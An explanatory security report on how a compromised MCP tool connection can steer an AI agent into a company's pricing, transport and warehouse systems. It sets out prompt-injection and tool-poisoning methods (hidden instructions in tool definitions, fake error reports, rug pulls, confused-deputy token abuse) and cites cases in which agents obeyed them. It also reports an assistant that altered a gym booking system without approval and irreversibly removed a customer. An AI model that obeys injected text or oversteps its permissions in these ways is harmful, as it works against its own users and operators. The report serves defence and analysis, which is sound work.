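# How a compromised AI tool connection can reach pricing, transport and warehouse systems, and which access restrictions limit it

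## Agents, tool connections and the operational systems behind them

An agent is a language model running in software that lets it choose and carry out actions through tools. Companies that store and ship goods have begun to connect agents to the systems that set their prices, book freight and run warehouses. An agent uses each of these systems through a tool connection, which consists of the server program the agent connects to, the definitions of the tools that program offers, the results it returns and the credential that authorizes calls.

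If one of an agent's connections is hostile, the permissions on that connection only partly determine what it can change in the business. An agent usually has several connections, and a single model reads what comes back from all of them before choosing its next action. Text from a read-only service may therefore influence a call to a service that can make changes. As of early December 2026, no known public report describes an attack that ran through an agent's tool connection into a pricing, transport or warehouse system. Estimates of the danger are based on incidents in other kinds of software, experiments, and inference from how the systems work.

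Most agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide from the US National Security Agency (NSA), calls it the de facto standard for this purpose. Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of the main developer kits at close to half a billion a month when the current version came out in July. Such counts include automated downloads, so they reflect heavy use but can't be used to tell how many companies use MCP.

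### The path of one tool call

Suppose a planner at a distribution company asks an agent whether a customer's order will arrive by Friday, and the agent has to look up the shipment in a transport system. The planner types the question into a program called the host, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The host connects to one or more Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that offer tools to the agent and pass its calls to the systems behind them. A server may run on the planner's own machine or on a vendor's computers. For each server, the host starts a separate client to handle the messages to it.

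The call then goes like this:

1. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server replies with a tool definition for each one: a name, a description in ordinary language and the format of the inputs.
2. The host merges the definitions from all its connected servers into one list that the model can read.
3. The model picks a tool from the list and writes a call, which consists of the tool's name and its inputs. Here the input is a shipment number.
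4. The host intercepts the call, asks a person to approve it if the company has set things up that way, and routes it to the right client. The client sends it to the server, normally with a credential attached.
5. The server passes the request to the transport system. That system checks whether the credential permits the action, then reads or changes the record.
6. The answer travels back through the server and the client to the host, which adds it to the conversation. The model reads this tool result and either replies to the planner or makes another call.

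The credential is often an access token, which a program sends with a request to show what the token's holder may do. The actions a token permits are its scope. The client may present one credential to the server, and the server may present a different one to the system behind it. Socket's listing *@cerebrochain/mcp-server* describes a small published logistics package in which the user writes an API key into the server program's settings, and the program uses that key to reach the logistics company's systems. In an arrangement like this, whoever controls the server program also controls the key. MCP recommends OAuth, a standard method for issuing tokens, but makes authorization optional.

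Human approval is optional too. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's section on tool calls, recommends that a person always be able to deny a call but does not require hosts to be built that way.

The standard does keep the servers separate. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation, which stays with the host, or "see into" other servers. A server that reports carrier delays therefore cannot query the warehouse system on its own or read what that system returned. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systematization of Knowledge* that the model does not connect directly to any data source either; the host mediates every exchange. But the host gives text from all the servers to one model, and separating the servers does not prevent that.

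### Where a server's text reaches the model

A server's text enters what the model reads at two points on this path: in the tool definitions and in the tool results. (Servers can also supply documents and prompt templates, but tools are the part of MCP that acts on other systems.)

Whoever runs the server writes the tool definitions, which normally reach the model before it calls any tool. A server can therefore put text in front of the model even if the model never uses its tools. Some hosts with many servers load definitions only as they need them, which reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. The server may also revise its list of tools later, and a host that has subscribed to such changes will fetch the new version and update what the model sees.

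Clients rarely check the tool definitions that servers send them. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven widely used clients and found that five had no mechanism for validating these definitions. The specification tells clients to distrust a definition's optional annotations, which describe how the tool behaves, unless they come from a trusted server. It gives no equivalent warning about the description, though the model relies on that part to decide when a tool is useful.

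The model receives a tool's results after a call. These can contain text, images, audio or structured data, and they include error messages. The specification advises clients to show the model any error from a failed tool so that it can correct its inputs and try again. An attacker's text can therefore reach the model through an error message just as well as through a successful result.

The text in a result often comes from people who don't run the server. A warehouse record may contain a delivery note that a customer typed, and an uncompromised server will pass the note along unchanged. ShipHero, which makes warehouse software, warns its customers that an agent with permission to change data "will treat some of that text as instruction." Placing text in material a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction is called prompt injection. ShipHero calls this a real failure mode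 but gives no incident, so its warning is a maker's judgment about its own product rather than a report of a documented attack.

### The operational systems and their connectors

Four kinds of software matter here.

A pricing engine calculates and publishes prices from costs, rules and market data, so changing one rule can alter many prices at once. Docs.rs' *Crate mcp_pricing*, the documentation for one published engine, lists components including a rule engine, customer segments, promotions, quotes and a "price waterfall", the series of adjustments between the list price and the price a customer pays.

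A transport management system (TMS) chooses carriers, books shipments, tracks them and settles freight bills. Oracle's *What Is a Transportation Management System?* says the system also helps a company make sure a shipment complies with the rules and has the right documents.

A warehouse management system (WMS) records stock and decides what is stored, picked and shipped. It directs receiving goods, putting them away, replenishing shelves, picking and packing, according to Parcel Industry's trade-press article *Understanding the Complex Landscape of WMS WCS and WES Warehouse Solutions*.

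A warehouse control system turns those tasks into commands for conveyors, cranes and robots. Infios' *Warehouse control system* describes it as the bridge between the WMS and the machines, and adds that it manages traffic and prevents collisions. The machines and their controllers are operational technology, the term for computers and controllers that monitor or move physical equipment. *Warehouse Software*, from the material-handling trade association MHI, notes that some vendors sell "warehouse execution systems" that combine parts of a WMS and a warehouse control system.

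Connectors between agents and several of these systems are already on the market. Shipwell (2026), a TMS maker, launched an MCP server in May with more than 90 listed tools. According to its documentation, an agent can read and change shipments, stops, carrier assignments, dock schedules and routing guides, which are the rules for choosing a carrier. It can read invoices, carrier contracts and tenders (offers of a load to a carrier) but cannot change them. These limits prevent an agent from changing some of the documents closest to payment, but still let it change who carries the goods and where they stop.

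ShipHero's server gives read-only access by default. If a customer chooses read-write access during setup, the agent can also make changes such as adding items to an order, removing an address hold or creating a shipment. *AI-Friendly WMS, Security-First*, a ShipHero article arguing for the company's own approach, says that a competitor markets a connection exposing 290 warehouse operations.

Pricing connectors vary more. In *Server Tools (MCP)*, Pricefx labels its server experimental and tells customers not to use it in production. Boomi, which sells software for linking business systems, documents a connector to the pricing service of the commerce platform VTEX with no such label. An agent can use this connector to create and delete fixed prices, and to update product prices across several price tables in one workflow.

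Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which holds a company's orders, purchasing, stock and accounts, gives an agent the broadest access. Microsoft offers an MCP server for its ERP software, Dynamics 365. An agent can use the server to create, read, update and delete records and to perform "nearly any function that's available to a user", but the system rejects calls to anything outside the security role the company assigns. ERP Today's *Microsoft Dynamics 365 ERP MCP Server* reports that Microsoft names Coca-Cola Beverages Africa as a customer using the server to run planning cycles autonomously.

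These documents show that the connectors exist and what they permit, but they contain much less information about how many companies have turned on write access, which lets an agent change records or trigger actions. Some published connectors have almost no users. The logistics package on Socket, for example, offers 20 tools and had seven downloads a week. None of the documentation lists tools for a warehouse control system, so an agent using these products would reach the machines only indirectly, by changing the requests that the warehouse management system (WMS) sends to the control system.

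### An invented distributor

A hypothetical distributor of plumbing supplies buys freight from outside carriers and runs one warehouse, where a control system moves cartons along conveyors on instructions from the warehouse management system (WMS). The distributor gives its planners an agent to help with late shipments, stock problems and price changes. The agent has five connections, all in one host.

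| Connection | Tools that read | Tools that write |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier-status service, run by an outside company | Look up a shipment's location; list reported delays | None |
| Email | Search messages | Send a message |
| TMS | View shipments; view carrier rates; view routing guides | Assign a carrier; change a delivery stop |
| Pricing engine | Look up a price; view pricing rules | Change a price |
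| WMS | Check stock; view orders; view outgoing shipments | Adjust a stock count; hold or release an order |

The agent has 17 tools, 6 of which can write data. It has no connection to the warehouse control system. Most of the operational write tools have counterparts in real products. Shipwell allows changes to carrier assignments and stops, Boomi's connector can change prices, and ShipHero's connector can remove a hold. The stock adjustment tool is an assumption, but Microsoft's general-purpose tools for updating records make it plausible.

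Compromising the carrier-status service could lead to changes at the distributor, even though it looks like the safest of the five services because its two tools are read-only. A thief who stole its credential could not use it to change anything there, but the service's tool definitions and results go to the same model that can assign carriers, change prices and release orders. An attacker's reach is the set of actions the attacker can cause from a given compromised connection. From this one, the reach could include anywhere from none to all six of the write tools, depending on whether the model acts on the service's text and on what restrictions there are between the model and the other systems. The other read tools can also add to the reach, since an agent that can view carrier rates and send email can disclose those rates.

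### Stating the threat

Security engineers use a threat model to specify the asset at risk, the attacker, the attacker's starting position and the path from there to the asset. A security question is ambiguous if any of these is missing. For example, the answer to "Could someone use the agent to reroute our freight?" depends on whether that person is a stranger who can email the company or an employee with a login to the transport management system (TMS).

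In a worked example from Huang and colleagues' study, an attacker runs or has taken over an MCP server and hides instructions in its tool descriptions. The agent's users tend to approve its calls without looking closely. The attacker wants the model to read sensitive files or send data out without anyone noticing, so the asset at risk is information.

The distributor's assets are the records that direct money and goods. In one possible threat model, the asset is the carrier assignment on each outgoing shipment, and the attacker is an outsider who wants a particular carrier to get the loads. The attacker controls the carrier-status server but has no account at the distributor and no stolen password. The server returns text that reads like an instruction, and the AI model follows it by calling the TMS tool for assigning carriers. The TMS accepts the call because it arrives with the distributor's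 own valid credential.

The evidence for that path is uneven. MCP's design means that the server's text reaches the model. Researchers have demonstrated that such text can lead an agent to misuse a different connection. The NSA guide describes a malicious server whose tool descriptions caused an agent to expose messages from a separate WhatsApp connection. That case involved reading private messages, not changing a business record. The last step, in which the TMS accepts the change, is an inference from how makers such as Microsoft describe their permission checks. These checks test what the agent's account is allowed to do, but not what led the agent to make the call.

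An attacker who has stolen the distributor's TMS token does not need to influence the model, because the token works without it. The attacker could reassign carriers directly but could not use that token to change a price in the separate pricing engine. Within the TMS, the token's scope would limit the attacker, and that scope may be wider than the five tools available to the agent.

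## What counts as a compromised tool connection

A tool connection that the agent may use is compromised when an attacker controls any part of it. That part can be the server program, a tool definition, text in a tool result or the credential. The definition covers a complete takeover of the plumbing distributor's carrier-status service, but also a thief who writes a message that the service passes on to the agent and so controls only a few lines of one tool result.

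The definition excludes connections that are only risky. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, lists excessive permissions as a threat in their own right. In one of its examples, a customer service agent has full control of a customer database that it only needs to read, and an attacker uses that access to issue refunds. The extra permission makes the attack worse, but the connection isn't compromised until an attacker controls part of it.

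This can happen in five ways:

- The server is malicious, either from the start or because an attacker hijacked an update.
- Someone changes a tool definition after the company has approved it.
- An attacker exploits a flaw in an honest server or in the software that starts it.
- An attacker steals the access token.
- An honest server relays hostile content that someone else wrote.

The table lists what the attacker controls at the outset in each case.

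| Case | Tool definitions | Tool results | Data sent to the tool | Credential | Code on the host's machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the server holds or receives one | Yes, if the server runs there |
| Changed definition | Yes | No | Can influence what the model sends | No | No |
| Exploited flaw | Depends on the flaw | Depends on the flaw | Depends on the flaw | Depends on the flaw | Depends on the flaw |
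| Stolen token | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Relayed content | No | Part of the text | Can influence what the model sends | No | Only if the agent can run commands |

The row for a changed definition applies to an attacker who can edit only the definitions. But someone who can edit them usually also runs the server, and so has everything listed in the row for a malicious server.

One kind of compromise can also lead to another. An attacker who runs code on the host's machine may find tokens stored there. Someone with a stolen token that has write access could add text to a shipment record, and an uncompromised server would later pass that text to the agent.

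### Malicious servers and hijacked updates

In September 2025 a developer published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. It copied an MCP server that the email company Postmark maintains on GitHub, and agents could use it to send email. The security company Koi, which discovered the attack, found that the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the developer a blind copy of every email that went through the server. Postmark said that it had nothing to do with the package and that its own service was unaffected.

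The developer didn't need to trick the model. The agent called the tool for a legitimate purpose and the tool sent the email as requested, but code that was not visible to the model also copied it. A filter that searches for instructions hidden in text would have found nothing. In the same way, a malicious transport server could book a different carrier from the one the model chose and return a confirmation for the chosen one, although this is an inference from how servers work and not a reported attack.

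Estimates of the number of victims and the amount of email captured are much weaker than the evidence for the added line of code. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use and counted each of those as an organization, which gave about 300. It then assumed that each organization sent 10 to 50 emails a day, or 3,000 to 15,000 in total. According to The Hacker News (2025), the package had 1,643 downloads in all. The developer uploaded it on September 15 and released the malicious version on September 17. The 15 clean versions were therefore available for only about two days, which is hard to reconcile with Koi's account that the tool had become part of developers' daily work.

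The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him. This prevented new installations but did not affect copies already running on other people's machines.

An attacker can also publish malicious updates to a real company's server. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists three malicious versions of an MCP server from Postman, which makes API testing software and is unrelated to Postmark. The entry links to reports on Shai-Hulud, a worm that was spreading through npm packages in November 2025. A customer who had installed the genuine Postman package could have received malicious code in a routine update.

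Some packages are malicious from the start. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a package that imitated the official MCP server for the PostgreSQL database. As soon as someone installed it, its code ran and transmitted the computer's name. No agent had to connect to the server, so limits on the agent's tools would not have prevented this.

What the attacker gets depends heavily on where the server runs. According to the Model Context Protocol's security policy, a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run." A malicious server on a vendor's computers doesn't have that advantage, but it still receives everything the agent sends to its tools.

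### Definitions that change after approval

A company may review a server's tool definitions when it first connects the server, then never check them again. Security researchers call a later, hostile change to those definitions a "rug pull". At the distributor, a new description for the shipment-lookup tool could contain an instruction to include the agreed freight rate with every request. The carrier-status company would then collect rates it has no reason to see.

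According to Shen and colleagues, MCP has no built-in way for a client to verify that a definition is still the one the user approved. How easily an attacker can exploit this depends partly on where the server runs. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that the operator of a remote server can change its descriptions at any time without any action by the victim. A local server needs a package update that the user must install, which gives the user a chance to review the change. However, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *When MCP Servers Attack* that a server's setup instructions can tell the host to fetch the newest package at every launch. A user who copies those instructions loses that chance.

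The evidence for this kind of compromise comes mainly from research. Shen and colleagues credit the security company Invariant Labs with identifying it, and the main sources they list are academic papers. Zhao and colleagues built demonstration servers for each of their 12 categories of attack, including one that covers rug pulls.

In the postmark-mcp attack, users also approved one version and later ran another. But Koi reports that the added line of code was the only change, so the tool definitions stayed the same. Pinning, which means recording the approved definitions and rejecting any others, would catch a changed description but would have missed this attack.

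### Honest servers with exploitable flaws

When an MCP server runs on the user's own machine, the host starts it by executing a command from a settings file. The two programs then exchange messages through standard input and output (stdio). In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reported that MCP's official developer kits will run whatever command the settings contain, even if no server starts.

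This is harmless as long as a trusted person writes the settings. OX Security found products that let outsiders write them, in some cases through a web page that required no login. In the coding tool Windsurf, prompt injection could cause a command to run without any action by the user. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the researchers first noticed the problem in an open-source program called GPT Researcher. They suspected a component made by the software company LangChain, then traced the behavior to Anthropic's original MCP code.

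OX Security ran commands on six live commercial platforms and listed vulnerabilities in ten products, three of which had patches when it published. This is good evidence that the problem occurs in practice. The company's larger figures, 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers, are estimates of potential exposure. They don't measure how many installations let an outsider supply the command.

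Anthropic declined to change the design. According to OX Security, Anthropic called the launch method a secure default and said that developers are responsible for checking inputs. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying the behavior was not "a valid security vulnerability" because the user has to approve the change to the settings file. Anthropic later revised its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters. Other companies responded similarly. The *Ox Security Report* from flyingpenguin quotes LangChain as saying that the application's author is responsible for checking inputs, and the coding-tool company Cursor as saying that users must accept the edit. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic had already donated MCP to a Linux Foundation body the previous December.

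Anthropic's point about approval is reasonable for tools that ask the user first, but it doesn't cover the Windsurf case or a public web page where a stranger supplies the command. Still, stdio is meant to start programs, so a product that lets strangers choose the program has a flaw of its own. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that GitHub's installation withstood the tests, which shows that developers can prevent the problem. OX Security's stronger argument is the practical one that a single restriction in the official kits would protect products whose developers don't know about the danger. On either view, the connection is compromised when an attacker exploits the behavior to run code on the host's machine.

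In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for flaws in the servers themselves. They collected 17,972 candidate projects from GitHub and four MCP marketplaces between April and July 2025. After removing duplicates, invalid entries and projects without tools, they had 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools.

The SCAN-MCP scanner first locates the code behind each tool. A language model then proposes ways that outside input could reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command or reading a file. The scanner also checks pairs of tools on the same server for cases where one tool's output or side effects could make the other dangerous. For example, one tool might block dangerous commands but run any script, while another can write files. An attacker could use the second to write a script containing a blocked command, then use the first to run it. Fixed rules discard implausible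 chains, and the model drafts a test for each one that remains.

The scanner produced 27,123 findings, of which 8,422 involved chains of tools. Most of the findings remain unconfirmed. To estimate how many were real, the researchers drew a sample of 100 servers and tried to reproduce all 150 findings on them in an isolated virtual machine. They reproduced 124 (83%), including 19 of the 20 chains, spread across nine servers. When they ran only the last tool in each of those 19 chains, the attack never worked, so a reviewer who tested tools one at a time could have missed all 19.

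The 83% figure measures the scanner's accuracy, not the share of servers with a vulnerability. The study also provides little evidence about the connectors that operational software companies run for their customers, because Zha and colleagues examined public code from mid-2025 rather than live services. None of the 20 chains in their sample came from a server with 50 or more tools, though such servers accounted for 31% of all chain findings. Shipwell's transport connector, which lists more than 90 tools, falls in that untested range.

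### Stolen tokens

Shen and colleagues list places where an agent's credentials may be exposed, including configuration files, environment variables and a computer's memory. A server that handles logins for another service can also keep a copy of each token that passes through it.

An attacker may be able to obtain a new token instead of stealing an existing one. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how this can happen through a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using it on behalf of a person who lacks that authority. Here the deputy is an MCP server that connects many clients to one outside service and uses the same identity for all of them. The attack has four steps:

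1. A user logs in and approves access. The outside service stores a cookie in the user's browser to record the approval.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the MCP server and sends the user a link.
3. The user clicks the link. The outside service recognizes the cookie and skips the approval screen.
4. The service's response goes to the attacker, who can exchange it for an access token.

The server can block this by asking the user to approve each new client separately, which the guidance requires. The guidance explains the mechanism but doesn't report an incident.

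The damage from a stolen token depends on which services accept it. A token for the distributor's carrier-status service should work only there. If the TMS server also accepted it without checking which service it was for, the thief could move from a read-only service to one that assigns carriers. The Model Context Protocol therefore forbids servers from accepting tokens that weren't issued for them. According to the protocol, when servers pass tokens along unchecked, the logs may also show the wrong source for a request, which makes a theft harder to investigate.

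### Honest servers that relay hostile content

Sentry collects error reports from software, and developers can connect it to AI coding agents through an MCP server. In June 2026 the security company Tenet Security showed that an outsider could use Sentry to take control of those agents, a technique the company called "agentjacking". *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the attack. Websites that use Sentry publish a key that lets anyone submit an error report. The attacker submits a false report that looks like it contains Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer asks an agent to fix outstanding errors, the agent retrieves the report and runs the attacker's code with the developer's privileges.

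Sentry's server works as designed throughout the attack. The attacker can't change the server's tool definitions or read its traffic, and controls only the text of one report. The attacker gets code to run on the developer's machine because the agent already had permission to run commands.

News reports differ on what the researchers found. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), the original account, says that more than 100 agents acted on false reports "in controlled testing" and that agents at real organizations also ran the test code. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* instead reports agents at more than 100 companies. Muncaster gives a success rate of 85% but not the number of attempts. Agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data, so a warning in the prompt was not a reliable defense.

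Tenet Security also counted 2,388 exposed organizations, which Muncaster explains had valid keys that an outsider could use to submit reports. The count doesn't show that each one had an agent reading those reports. Even those that did were exposed rather than compromised, since no attacker had submitted anything yet. If exposure counted as compromise, every agent that reads customer emails or delivery notes would have a compromised connection all the time.

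According to SC Media, Sentry added a content filter after Tenet reported the problem, but a broader fix remains difficult because agents treat untrusted output as commands. The distributor's email connection has the same weakness, since anyone who knows the address can send the agent text. The Sentry tests involved coding agents, which can often run commands, so their success rate can't be applied directly to a planner's agent.

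### Hard cases

A tool connection can return wrong data without being compromised. If the carrier-status service reports a delay because a tracking device is faulty, and the agent moves the load to another carrier, this is a malfunction because no attacker controls any part of the connection. If someone enters false delays to win the replacement bookings, the connection is compromised, even though the result contains no instructions. Zhao and colleagues likewise include disinformation among the attacks possible through a tool's output. A filter for prompt injection wouldn't detect a false delay, and a human planner might believe it too.

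A stolen employee account usually doesn't compromise the tool connection. A thief who logs in to the TMS with a planner's password can reassign carriers but doesn't control any part of the agent's connection. If the thief opens the agent and types a request, someone posing as an employee is misusing the agent, but the connection itself is still not compromised. There are two exceptions. If the agent's connection uses the planner's own credential, the thief may now hold that credential. And if the thief writes instructions into a shipment record that the agent later reads, the TMS connection is relaying hostile content.

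An agent can also do harm without an attacker. In August 2026, Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), published advice after news reports about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system without approval so that it could book further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. ASD described this as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated goal in a way the user did not intend.

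The gym case is not a compromise, because the assistant was trying to do what its user had asked. Checking server identity or token security would not have prevented this. A booking system that enforced its own time limits and prevented one customer from removing another would have stopped the assistant, as well as an attacker attempting the same changes. Some restrictions on operational systems therefore protect against both attackers and uncompromised assistants.

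### What published threat models assume

MCP security researchers make different assumptions about who is honest, which affects what they can conclude. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker wrote the server and that everyone else is benign, including the user and the makers of the host and model. This assumption fits postmark-mcp well, but it excludes stolen tokens, flaws in honest servers and hostile text from third parties, so it would not cover agentjacking.

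Zha and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that the servers are not malicious and the attacker is a remote user who can call the tools but has no special privileges. They exclude insiders, social engineering and attack chains that involve more than one server. At the distributor, an outsider can email the agent but can't call its tools. The flaws they found would matter there only if the outsider first influenced the agent or got access to the server some other way.

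Huang and colleagues' worked example uses hostile tool descriptions, so it covers a changed tool definition but not an attacker who never touches the server. Earlier studies include other cases. According to Zhao and colleagues, one by Guo and colleagues catalogues 31 attacks and includes malicious users, whom Zhao and colleagues' own model excludes by assumption.

Shen and colleagues aimed for wider coverage and considered more than one attacker. They divided MCP into four areas: the user's approval decisions, the client, the messages and the server. For each area, they asked what an adversary could control, inject, forge or exhaust. They compared the resulting threats with existing security lists, then kept only those with evidence of a successful attack in a laboratory or in real use. The remaining 38 threats include token theft, changed definitions, malicious packages and hostile text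 in outside data, so the catalogue covers all five kinds of compromise described here.

The catalogue's evidence requirement keeps out speculation but also excludes attacks that no one has tried yet. None of the 38 threats specifically concerns physical equipment. The other threat models also focus on different assets. Zhao and colleagues consider harm to the local machine, the model and the user, and Zha and colleagues list files, secrets, tool outputs and the model's context. A successful attack in one of their experiments doesn't show that a pricing engine would accept a false price or that a warehouse system would release the wrong order.

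## How control of one connection spreads to other systems

An attacker who controls one tool connection can affect a company's other systems in three ways:

- Use the connection's own credential on every system that accepts it.
- Steer the agent into using its other tools on the attacker's behalf.
- Supply false data to software or agents that act on it automatically.

Each route depends on a different failure. An attacker can use a stolen credential even if the agent is switched off, but steering the agent works only if the model follows the attacker's text. False data can cause harm even when the model follows its own company's instructions correctly. A restriction that blocks one route may leave the others open, so a company has to work out what an attacker could reach through each.

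### Reach through the credential

This reach is the easiest to calculate because it depends only on what the token permits and which systems accept it. At the plumbing distributor, the carrier-status credential can reach none of the six write tools, while the TMS and WMS credentials can each reach at least two.

On some servers, an attacker may not need to steal credentials. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a survey of MCP servers on the open internet, found no OAuth layer on 91.8% of the live servers it audited, though a server can check callers in other ways. Many of the servers were probably experiments rather than business systems, since 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within about three days.

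A program can sometimes use a credential that it doesn't hold. One MCP server for WhatsApp relied on a helper program that was logged in to the user's account. Until version 0.2.1, the helper accepted requests from any program running under the same user on the same computer. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46555*, an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, lists "sibling MCP servers" among these programs. A hostile server on that machine could therefore have sent messages from the user's account, with private files attached, without influencing the model. OSV's July 2026 entry on the flaw lists its severity as high, but neither entry describes an actual attack.

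The distributor's carrier-status service runs on another company's computers, so it couldn't exploit a flaw like this one. The service currently can't reach any write tools, but if the distributor installed it as a package on a planner's machine, it could reach whatever the other programs on that machine left unprotected.

### The confused deputy

Steering exploits a weakness much older than MCP. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The story is set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

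1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a system directory and gave it permission to write files there, so that it could record statistics about its use.
2. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
3. The company's billing records were in the same system directory. A user learned the name of that file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
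4. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write in the directory. It could, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler needed the user's authority to write the debugging file and the company's permission on its home directory to write the statistics, but it could not specify which one it was using for a given file. A user could therefore name a file in that directory for the debugging output, and the operating system would let the compiler write to it.

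Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found problems with each. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to any file in the system directory, because some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It couldn't check for the billing file's name either, because other files were sensitive too and someone could add more later. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first, but became dangerous when someone gave the compiler the extra permission.

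Tymshare added a system command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are objects that both identify a resource and authorize its use. Under that design, a user who wanted debugging output would have to give the compiler a capability for the file, and a user with no right to the billing records would have no capability for them to give.

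The distributor's agent is in a similar position to the compiler. It holds the company's credentials for the TMS, pricing engine and WMS, and it reads text from people who have no authority over those systems. Like Tymshare's operating system, the TMS checks only whether the program making the request has permission.

An agent is also harder to repair than Hardy's compiler. The compiler received a file name in a field meant for one, and the engineers could trace the fault to one permission. An agent has to interpret ordinary language from many sources and identify which parts are requests.

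### Why agents are easily confused

Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, a set of security tests for models that use MCP, give a compact description of how an agent chooses an action:

$$a_t \sim M(\cdot \mid h, p, S_t, R_{\leq t})$$

Before each action, the model takes as input the host's standing instructions, the user's task, the tool definitions from all the servers, and the tool results received so far. Nothing in this process limits a server's text to influencing decisions about that server's own tools. For example, a sentence in the definition of a carrier-status tool can affect the probability of a call to the transport management system (TMS) as readily as a sentence in a TMS tool's definition can.

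A tool definition's position in the prompt also matters. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which the client adds tool names and descriptions to the system prompt. Companies normally put their own rules for the agent there, so a hostile definition appears alongside those rules.

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software kit that handles the messages between the model and its tools. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) inspected the code of 11 frameworks and found that all of them passed tool descriptions to the model without checking the contents. They filed five reports about the problem with four vendors, who rejected all five.

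This means the defense depends mostly on the model. AI companies train models to give some sources more weight than others, but a trained model doesn't always do so, whereas an operating system's permission check gives the same result every time. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A model can also recognize an attack and still follow it. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 failed 10 times, and in 4 of those cases it identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the call the attacker wanted.

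Services that aren't criminal also send instructions to AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Chinese cloud provider had been sending agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. This is an example of the first step of steering in a live commercial service. Alibaba Cloud said the prompts were meant to protect it against abuse and that it would stop sending them.

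### The WhatsApp demonstration

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed how one connection could take control of what an agent did with another, a demonstration the NSA guide later cited. *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent connected to a legitimate WhatsApp server and a malicious server that offered a simple tool for looking up a daily fact.

1. The hostile server first supplied a harmless definition, which the user approved.
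2. The second time the server started, it supplied a new definition. This contained instructions to change the recipient of any outgoing WhatsApp message and to add the user's earlier chats to the text.
3. The user asked the agent to send an ordinary message. The agent called the honest WhatsApp tool but used the attacker's number and included the chat history.
4. The client asked the user to approve the call. The approval window showed a phone number and what looked like a short greeting, while the stolen chats were out of view to the right.

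The hostile tool's definition was enough for the attack to work, even though the agent never called the tool. Running the hostile server in an isolated environment would not have helped, since the attack didn't depend on the server's code. In another variant, which the programmer Simon Willison described at the time, the agent does call the hostile tool. That tool's definition adds an extra input and contains an instruction for the model to fill it with the contents of a private file.

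The altered message is the experimental case most like the threat the distributor faces. The user had asked for a message, so they expected a request to approve one. Similarly, a planner who asks the agent to rebook a late load expects to approve a carrier assignment. If the agent has substituted a different carrier, the planner has to notice one wrong name in an otherwise expected request. No one has published a test of that case.

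Invariant Labs also ran the attack without a malicious server. An outsider sent the user a WhatsApp message, and when the agent listed recent chats, the uncompromised server returned that message along with the others. The agent then leaked the user's contacts. This version was harder to get working, and the researchers had to disguise the message text as part of the chat data. They suggested that models may give tool results less weight than tool definitions. Neither experiment measured how often the attack would succeed.

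### The procurement scenario

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an organization that uses an AI agent to approve purchases and correspond with vendors. To avoid delays, the organization gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output.

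An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to modify contracts and approve payments. Because the changes come from a trusted identity, they trigger no alerts and look legitimate in the audit logs. The agencies call this a confused deputy.

The guidance presents the scenario as an illustration, not a real incident, and gives little detail on the most important step, which is how the attacker gets from the tool to other systems. A compromised tool doesn't automatically acquire the privileges of the agent that calls it. The tool might hold a credential that works on other systems, or the text it returns might steer the model. The guidance mentions "carefully crafted requests" that exploit the agent's privileges, which suggests steering. If so, the attack succeeds only when the model complies.

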